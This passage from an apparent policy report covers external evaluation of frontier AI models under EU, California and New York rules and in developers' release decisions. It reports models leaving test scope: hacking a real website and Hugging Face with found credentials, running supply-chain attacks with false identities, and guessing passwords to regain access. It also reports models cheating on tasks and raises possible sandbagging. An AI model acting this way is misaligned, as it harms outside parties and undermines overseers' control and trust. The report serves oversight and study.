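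AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require auditors to assume even less. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level was technically or organisationally feasible at the time.

METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the assessment fell far short of AAL-4, the highest level. METR's study of Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, including interviews and internal data on the company's work, but it covered only one subject. The limits of the available checks suggest why AAL-4 is so difficult to reach. A company can keep a document out of a reading room, and a cryptographic proof can establish only a narrow fact about a model's response.

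Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. For example, if an audit assumes that customers cannot fine-tune a model, its conclusions would no longer apply once the developer allows fine-tuning. The public could receive a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full text.

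### The summer 2026 testing incidents

Developers need some assurance about what evaluators do with their models, especially when safeguards are off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted outside the intended boundaries of cyber tests run by two external partners.

The first was the UK AI Security Institute, which had asked models to attack simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and OpenAI's cyber filters were off so that the institute could measure the models' underlying ability. The instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not cover how the models were allowed to use the open internet.

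The institute identified 19 events outside the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The server set-up did not work, and there is no evidence that any real outside system contacted it. The other 17 events involved another company's models. The test began on July 25, and the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. It contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and told OpenAI on August 3.

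The second partner, Irregular, had told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In one task, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found. Irregular paused the tests and found no effects beyond the site's own data, although its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account.

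The written test conditions were incomplete at the institute and wrong at Irregular. A configuration record should therefore include both the network access a model's instructions allow and the access it actually has. Someone also needs to check the connection before the test starts.

OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on test conditions with outside testers. The review was to cover how to identify higher-risk tests, agree on their scope, and decide on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests, handling login details, and reporting incidents. At the end of August, METR reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

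Stricter conditions could make some tests less informative. A model without internet access may score lower than it would for a real attacker, who could let it download tools. Closer monitoring by the developer could also expose an evaluator's private tasks. Evaluators could reduce that risk by monitoring the tests themselves and sending the developer only a record of outside connections and any incidents.

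## Laws, standards and agreements that require disclosure

METR's terms with developers are private agreements that a company can change before its next model. Laws and shared standards can settle some terms in advance, but most require a developer to inform a regulator or the public, and few require it to inform the people who test the model.

### Where documents go under EU rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only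 the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The table shows who receives each kind of documentation. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and downstream providers are companies that build products on someone else's model.

| Instrument | What the developer documents | Who receives it | When | Does an external evaluator see it? |
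|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI and the Model Documentation Form | Design, training process, data, computation and energy use | AI Office; downstream providers get part of it | Ready at release, then on request | Not by right |
| EU Model Report | Test methods and results, samples, safeguards, reasons for release | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Not by right |
| Measure 10.1 | Detailed records of the design, tests and safeguards | AI Office | On request | Not by right |
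| Measure 10.2 | Summary of risk results and safeguards | The public | No fixed deadline | Yes, once it is public |
| Appendix 3 | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets, past results | Evaluation teams | During the evaluation | Yes, as far as "appropriate" |

Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers to document much of what an evaluator would want to know about training, including how they obtained, selected and filtered their data. For models with systemic risk, they must also document test strategies and results, adversarial testing and fine-tuning. The Model Documentation Form is a template for the part of the annex that applies to all general-purpose models. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires a company to have this information ready when the model goes on the market and to keep old versions for ten years.

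A business that builds a chatbot on the model can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer normally has 14 days to provide it. This chapter gives no such right to a biosecurity group that tests the same model for weapons knowledge. It encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to.

### The EU Model Report

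The fullest disclosure is the EU Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to include all test results relevant to systemic risk and to explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities and how its scores compare with human scores. Several of these details were missing from the public reports that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025.

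Signatories must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a test looks like but will probably miss an occasional problem. If a model cheats in 4% of its runs, close to the rate METR confirmed in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, five random runs have only an 18% chance of including any cheating, compared with 98% for a hundred runs. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it has to suspect that it needs one.

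Other parts of the report cover facts that METR has had to request privately. The developer describes its training method and data, how these differ from those of its other models, and which versions it will release. It outlines its plans for the model's development over the next six months. It also reports changes that affect the wider risk, such as reasoning traces becoming harder for people to read.

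The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report at once with its reasons for release and any major changes to the risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to contain the full test results or the samples, so these could arrive three weeks after customers start using the model.

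Signatories have to update the report if their case for the model's safety weakens materially, for example because they trained the model further, gave it new tools or increased the computation it uses to answer. Better testing methods can also require an update. For their most capable models, signatories generally send an update at least every six months.

External evaluators contribute to the Model Report but have no right to read it. The developer attaches their reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and describes the access and resources they had. Alternatively, the developer can arrange for the evaluators to send that description directly to the AI Office.

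Suppose a developer removes virology papers from its training data and explains this in the Model Report, which the AI Office receives but an outside evaluator does not. The evaluator sees a low virology score and suspects sandbagging. AI Office staff could recognize the filter as the likely cause when they read the evaluator's report, but by then the evaluator may have used its last few days investigating the wrong explanation.

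The records under Measure 10.1 have the same limitation, because signatories have to hand them over only if the AI Office asks. The records include a detailed description of the model's architecture, its evaluations and its safeguards, and signatories must keep them for at least ten years after release. Signatories must also be able to document their key decisions and justify their choice of methods. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a bad test.

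Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information. A signatory could meet this standard without disclosing which checkpoint, token budget or harness produced a score.

### What the Code gives evaluators

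An outside evaluator's claim to information comes mainly from Appendix 3. Signatories must arrange independent external evaluations unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. If they cannot find one, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk.

Samwald and colleagues list the same resources for a developer's own testers and for outside testers. Both groups should receive information that includes the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results. Their model access should include the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, reasoning traces, activations and gradients. They should also have enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find software faults or refusals that lower a score.

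This list covers most of the causes of a false negative, but the developer has to provide the information only "as appropriate" for the risk and the test method. The developer initially decides what is appropriate, and the Code gives evaluators no procedure for contesting that decision. If an evaluator asks what a data filter removed, the developer could reply that the information isn't relevant. The evaluator can record the refusal in its report to the AI Office, but it may not get an answer before release.

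The drafters offer 20 business days only as an example of a period appropriate for most risks and methods. That period has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. METR had half that time for each of its tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026, although Anthropic has signed the Code and the AI Office could by then enforce the law. This doesn't establish a breach, because Anthropic could argue that METR needed less time for tests it had already built, and another evaluator may have had longer.

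The Code has firmer rules for protecting the evaluator's confidentiality. Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. Bucknall and colleagues were unsure whether evaluators had this assurance, and evaluators still have no easy way to check that a company complies.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators therefore have stronger protection than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but these terms do not cover the developer's documents or testing before release.

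### Evaluations by the Commission

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act also allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself when a company's documents are insufficient to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more, including to source code, model weights and the servers that run the model. The Commission sets a deadline and can order the developer to switch off logging that would record the tests, so experts could keep their questions private without a secure enclave. The rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

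In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It can also fine a developer that obstructs it, whereas a developer that refuses a private evaluator risks only criticism.

Suitable experts may be hard to find. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Evaluators who have recently worked with unreleased models often did so under an agreement with a developer. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but the most experienced candidates may have more ties for the Commission to consider. The Commission can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the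 panel's 60 members in June.

These powers suit an investigation better than a routine test in the weeks before release, because the AI Office must first consult a board of member states and the Commission must adopt a formal decision on access. The AI Office is still working out who should do routine tests and on what terms. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a plan to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts there wanted clearer criteria for financial and management independence.

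The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluations, in which outsiders have employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. Its *Call for participants*, from November 27, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. It asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models the company uses only internally, and whether they should hear in advance about new training methods. It also asks how to resolve disputes over an assessment's scope and on what grounds a company could redact a report. The Code leaves most of these questions to the developer and the evaluator.

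### The first EU inquiries

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and their first major test concerns accidents during model evaluations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

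*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office can therefore ask a company what its outside evaluators received, as well as what they found.

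On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

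In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the disputed question of whether the AI Act covers such accidents. The law applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that an escape during a test falls outside the law.

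Bloomberg's sources suggested avoiding this problem by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives that view some support, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Signatories to the Code also accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so the Commission would have to show that the duty in Article 55 applies despite the exemption. This would be easier if a model involved was already on the market at the time, since the exemption covers only work before release.

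The choice of interpretation matters for documentation because most of the evidence about a new model comes from testing before release. On the narrow interpretation, the Commission might have to wait until the developer puts the model on the market before it can demand records of a dangerous test. The deadline for the EU Model Report also depends on the model going on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research might never have a deadline.

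### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, relies mostly on publication. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

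The law doesn't require a company to use an outside evaluator or to give one any information. A company that used none can comply by saying so. Even when a company did use one, readers may not learn much, because a statement such as "An external organisation tested the model before release" could describe three days with the public version or a month with a helpful-only version and full internal results. Companies can also redact trade secrets and material whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

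SB 53 covers developers' internal use of frontier models, which the EU Model Report may miss. About every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are confidential, so outside evaluators don't see them either. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives evaluators somewhat more reason to rely on what a company publishes, but not on what it tells them in private.

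The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with rules modelled on California's, to start on January 1, 2027. The new rules focus on what large developers publish about their safety practices and risk assessments, which is less useful to evaluators than the test records would have been.

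The agreed version is stricter than California's law in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. The agreed version also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Neither state gives private evaluators a right to model access, documents or a minimum testing period.

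### Voluntary standards and government agreements

Evaluators have tried to set minimum terms themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators founded and chaired by the nonprofit research organisation Transluce, issued AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and openness in reporting. It has no legal force, so its main use is in negotiations, where an evaluator can refuse terms that fall below it or tell readers which conditions a company didn't meet.

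Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conditions on independence are too weak. The employment check misses people who recently left an AI company, consulted for one or have a job offer pending. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling it. Stricter wording could close these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator who expects to need access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. This is harder to fix, because a checklist cannot remove that pressure while companies choose who gets access.

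The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, after leaders of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies would embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff. Evaluators would disclose the access they had and the terms they worked under. OpenAI's power in June to block some of METR's conclusions would be hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

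Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the companies' commitments but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A promise of "employee-like access" is also ambiguous, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. An evaluator with a junior engineer's permissions might not be able to open the training records.

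Government institutes also depend on agreements. In August 2024, the US institute now called CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on testing. The UK's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. Disclosures under these agreements go to the institutes, and the public learns only what the institutes or the companies decide to publish.

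These arrangements have given the institutes better model versions than most private evaluators get, such as the GPT-5.5 checkpoint that refused fewer requests. But they have not guaranteed enough time, or even access. The UK institute had only a short time to test Claude Opus 4.6 and was reportedly denied access to Mythos 5.1. The British government's assurance in October that early access would continue is therefore weaker than a legal right.

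### Binding rules and lists that age

The argument for binding rules is that they would make access depend less on a company's goodwill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. "Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes also assess models, but they too need the companies' consent. Brundage and colleagues add that publication alone cannot solve the problem, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. By their argument, even with more laws like SB 53, someone outside the company would still need secure access to the evidence.

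The main objection is that a list of required documents soon goes out of date. Annex XI, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers parameter count and energy use but doesn't mention harnesses, reasoning settings or token budgets, all of which can now greatly change a dangerous-capability score. The Commission can amend the annex as technology develops, but new models arrive every few months. A fixed testing period, such as twenty days, may also be longer than an evaluator needs for a minor update and far too short for a laboratory study with human participants.

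Fixed rules can also encourage companies to do the minimum. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might point to a completed form as evidence of care even though the form didn't cover the risk that mattered. Evaluators haven't settled on a template for their own reports. According to an account published by AISI, a template could be useful, but it is unclear how flexible it should be, given the range of tests.

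The Code tries to stay current by tying many duties to "best practice" or "the state of the art" instead of a fixed list. But best practice depends on what developers accept, so if every developer withholds its training data, withholding it can look like best practice. The state of the art is a higher standard, but proving that a company fell short of it is harder than proving that it missed a deadline.

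A law could avoid part of this choice by specifying the procedure but not the questions. An evaluator would send written questions, and the developer would have to answer each by a set date or give its reason for refusing. The regulator would receive a copy of the exchange before the model's release. Evaluators could then ask about token budgets or evaluation awareness as soon as they saw the need, without an amendment to the law. Developers would object to the workload and the risk of leaks, so the law would need to limit the number of questions and penalize evaluators who break confidence.

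The law could also penalize false answers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can already fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. No such penalty applies to false answers on METR's assurance checklist, although METR's conclusion may depend just as heavily on the answers it receives.

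## How documents and test results shape release decisions

None of the laws described above sets a test score at which a developer must withhold a model. Developers choose that point themselves in their safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies typically set out when to run evaluations and who oversees them. They also commit the company to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before suitable safeguards are in place.

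### From a test result to a release

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage decision. In the capability assessment, the developer tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and, in the mitigation assessment, judges whether they work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A false negative in the first stage is especially harmful because the developer may never check whether its safeguards are strong enough for the model's real ability.

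| Step | What the developer relies on | How an outside finding can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Scores, transcripts, settings | A reviewer shows that a test measures the wrong ability |
| External tests | Evaluators' reports | An evaluator draws out an ability the developer missed |
| Comparison with a threshold | Test results and expert judgement | A repeated test moves a borderline score across the line |
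| Choice of safeguards | The capability rating, records of attacks | A new jailbreak forces a fix |
| Sign-off | A recommendation and its supporting evidence | The finding persuades the people who decide |
| Publication | The model report | Too late for the launch, but the developer can still restrict access |

The Forum advises outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reviews of test methods are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design.

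Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and top management can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. All three bodies belong to the company, so an outside finding can influence a decision only if it reaches them and they take it seriously.

Knowing how an evaluator ran a test can change the right decision even when the score stays the same. Suppose strong safeguards would cause 5 units of harm through delay and lost use, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause 100. If the safeguards would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model, they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. In the earlier invented example, a low score left a 2.4% chance of danger after good elicitation and an 11% chance after poor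 elicitation. The developer could reasonably do without the safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

A developer that has already added the safeguards has less need to know exactly what the model can do. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that it may then discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable for that release, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later assesses a successor.

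### Replacing new tests with a comparison

A developer can also argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Anthropic made this argument in July 2026 when judging the risk that Opus 5 might cause harm through its own misaligned actions. It compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies, so Anthropic kept its risk rating of "very low".

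Anthropic relied on a similar comparison, with Mythos 5, when it decided to run only automated biology tests on Opus 5. But Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of those tests. In one, which 57 human specialists had also attempted, the models had to predict how RNA sequences behave and design better ones. Opus 5 had the higher median score on both parts. It fell slightly behind on most measures only when both models could study eight graded earlier attempts.

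Anthropic gave more weight to the protein-design project, in which Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work. Both attempts used an early version of the model, and later training might have fixed the problem. The reasoning is also partly circular, because Anthropic limited its testing on the grounds that Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5, but needed tests to establish that. Anthropic may have formed a provisional view of Opus 5 from earlier checkpoints. If so, a record of the results it had at the time would answer the objection.

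Failing to find a difference between two models is weaker evidence than showing that the new one is no more capable. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Because of these intervals, Anthropic called the scores statistically indistinguishable. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in favour of Mythos 5 to 7 points in favour of Opus 5. A developer could make the argument stricter by setting the largest gap it would tolerate in advance, then showing that the whole interval falls below that limit.

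Two models can score about the same on an easy test and differ widely on a harder one. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. On the easy version, Opus 5 achieved an average speed-up of about 69 times and Mythos 5 about 70. On a harder version that starts from code already optimised, Opus 5 achieved 14.2 times and Mythos 5 only 8.4. Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on two other tasks, writing a compiler and forecasting, so the comparison depends on which tasks the developer includes.

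| What the developer has to show | Record it needs | How the argument can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The older model had a full assessment | Complete test reports, with checkpoints and dates | The older model had itself passed by comparison with another |
| The new model is no more capable | Both models' scores under the same conditions, with margins of error | The tests are too easy or too noisy to separate the models |
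| It creates no new route to harm | Differences in training, tools and customers | A new tool makes a new kind of attack possible |
| Its protection is as good | The safeguards on each model | The developer has relaxed a filter |
| The old conclusion still holds | Later findings about the older model | Better elicitation has since revealed more ability |

Anthropic relaxed one filter for Opus 5. Unlike Fable 5, the model lets all users search source code for security flaws, which helps programmers protect their software. An assessment of Fable 5 therefore could not by itself cover this use, but Anthropic had direct evidence of Opus 5's cybersecurity capabilities. On a test of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and 2 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 looks weaker than Mythos 5 but far more dangerous than Opus 4.8, so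 the choice of reference model affects how dangerous it appears.

The EU Code of Practice formally accepts this kind of argument. A signatory doesn't have to arrange external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. In outline, the new model must have no materially different risk scenario, its scores on quick benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and it must have no known difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

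The second condition can be hard to apply. A software update to the virology test reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Read strictly, the July result would count against the exemption and the September result would support it.

The exemption also removes a chance for an external evaluator to find errors in the developer's claim of similarity.

Errors can build up when a developer clears each model by comparing it with the one before. Suppose a developer fully assesses one model, and each of the next five gains 3 points over its predecessor, which is too little for the developer's tests to detect. The fifth would be 15 points above the fully assessed model, even though every comparison found no difference. Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one would reveal the change.

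OpenAI used a similarity argument more selectively for GPT-5. The Pro version was the same model with extra parallel computation, so OpenAI treated the standard version's results as good evidence for Pro on ordinary safety tests. But it tested Pro separately in biology, where the model was close to a threshold and the extra computation could raise its score.

### GPT-5 and the precautionary rating

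OpenAI published the *GPT-5 System Card* on August 7, 2025, the day it released the model. It treated the model's reasoning version as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this. OpenAI described the model as "on the cusp" and wanted to be ready for later updates that might be more capable.

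The test results were mixed. GPT-5 beat the median expert on virology troubleshooting but not on correcting published laboratory protocols. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it scored above the 80th-percentile expert but below the experts' consensus answers. These results would probably not have justified safeguards if OpenAI had required proof of danger first.

OpenAI disclosed that it ran its dangerous-capability tests with the model set to write longer answers than customers could request, and that it used a helpful-only version where relevant. It also warned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow for small sets of questions.

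The card gives the dates of the two versions SecureBio tested, one with safeguards from July 13 and a helpful-only one from July 26. SecureBio ran each test ten times and found GPT-5 about as capable as OpenAI's earlier model o3. On questions about human pathogens, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the version with safeguards scored 53.7%. Because the card labels the versions, a reader can see that removing safeguards did not raise the score on this test. The training that removed them may have lowered it.

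If OpenAI produced the helpful-only version on July 26, SecureBio had at most 12 days with it before release. The precautionary rating made the short testing time less serious, because OpenAI had already decided to apply the "High" safeguards and only evidence of a much greater danger would have required a higher rating. SecureBio also provided useful evidence for the second stage of the decision. The version with safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests and long written tasks.

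### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reached its rating before most of the outside evidence was public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "Critical" cyber ability |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms the rating |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes a study of supply-chain attacks by Astra in simulations |
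| December 1 | The institute publishes results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August announcement to internal tests from the previous few days and to expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but still planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

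A model can reach "Critical" either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives evidence mainly for the first. In expert-led tests, Astra combined unknown flaws to break out of a protected browser and run commands on the computer. It also took full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

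OpenAI notes that Astra's benchmark results on exploiting browser flaws came from a version with special access for defensive security work. The results therefore do not measure what an ordinary customer could do.

In the second stage of the decision, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

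Zero Energy is relevant to the second route to "Critical" because the model has to carry out a whole attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute concluded that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help, which supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

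GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With 95% confidence, its true success rate in these conditions is therefore at least 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test conditions limit what this result shows. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring underlying ability. But no security team was defending the network, and a real company might detect and stop an attack that lasted five hours. A set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

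Another outside evaluation was less conclusive. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate on "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Someone who had seen only these results could reasonably have doubted that Astra was at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had stronger evidence from its own experts, and as with GPT-5, a cautious rating protected against the more harmful mistake of underrating the model.

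### When results arrive after release

The Zero Energy results appeared almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, by which time GPT-6.2 Astra was also public. They supported a decision OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had rated Astra too low, customers could have used it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

Late results are still useful because a developer can tighten its filters, restrict access or change how it tests the next model, and possible targets can improve their defences. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. But a developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

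A publication date doesn't show when the developer learned of a result. The institute's September study found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created false identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects. AISI published the study 25 days after the release, but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had covered such behaviour earlier that month. Developers could remove this uncertainty by reporting when they received each outside result and what they did about it.

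### Whether an outside finding has delayed a release

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, which shows that evidence of a dangerous ability can slow a launch. But OpenAI says the first warning came from its own tests and from unnamed experts, not from an external evaluator. The published accounts of the releases discussed here describe no external capability test that delayed a release or moved a model across a threshold.

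OpenAI has changed its safeguards in response to findings from outside testers. Before GPT-5's release, two groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages or emails. They reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. OpenAI changed the product's protections before launch and left some of the remaining problems for later. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also led to changes, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

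Having time for testing probably helped with GPT-5's biology safeguards. The UK institute began testing them in May 2025, about three months before release, and met OpenAI roughly once a week, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Such a schedule lets a developer fix a weakness and have the evaluators try again without delaying the launch.

A capability finding is harder to act on in the last few days before release because the developer may need a new set of safeguards, more security or a different plan for who gets access. This could explain why the known changes mostly concern safeguards. Developers may also have delayed releases because of outside findings without disclosing the reason, since evaluators often cannot publish confidential results.

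### Risks that begin inside the company

Even a test completed before release can come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during the company's internal cyber tests, in which safeguards were reduced so that staff could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

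When staff use a model internally, they produce evidence about its capabilities but also create risk. Anthropic's main reason for judging that Opus 5 could not replace its researchers was that they had used it extensively in their daily work. During internal use, an intermediate version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Attempts to get around restrictions or reach a service illegitimately occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic did not consider these attempts a significant risk, but any harm from them would have occurred before the system card existed.

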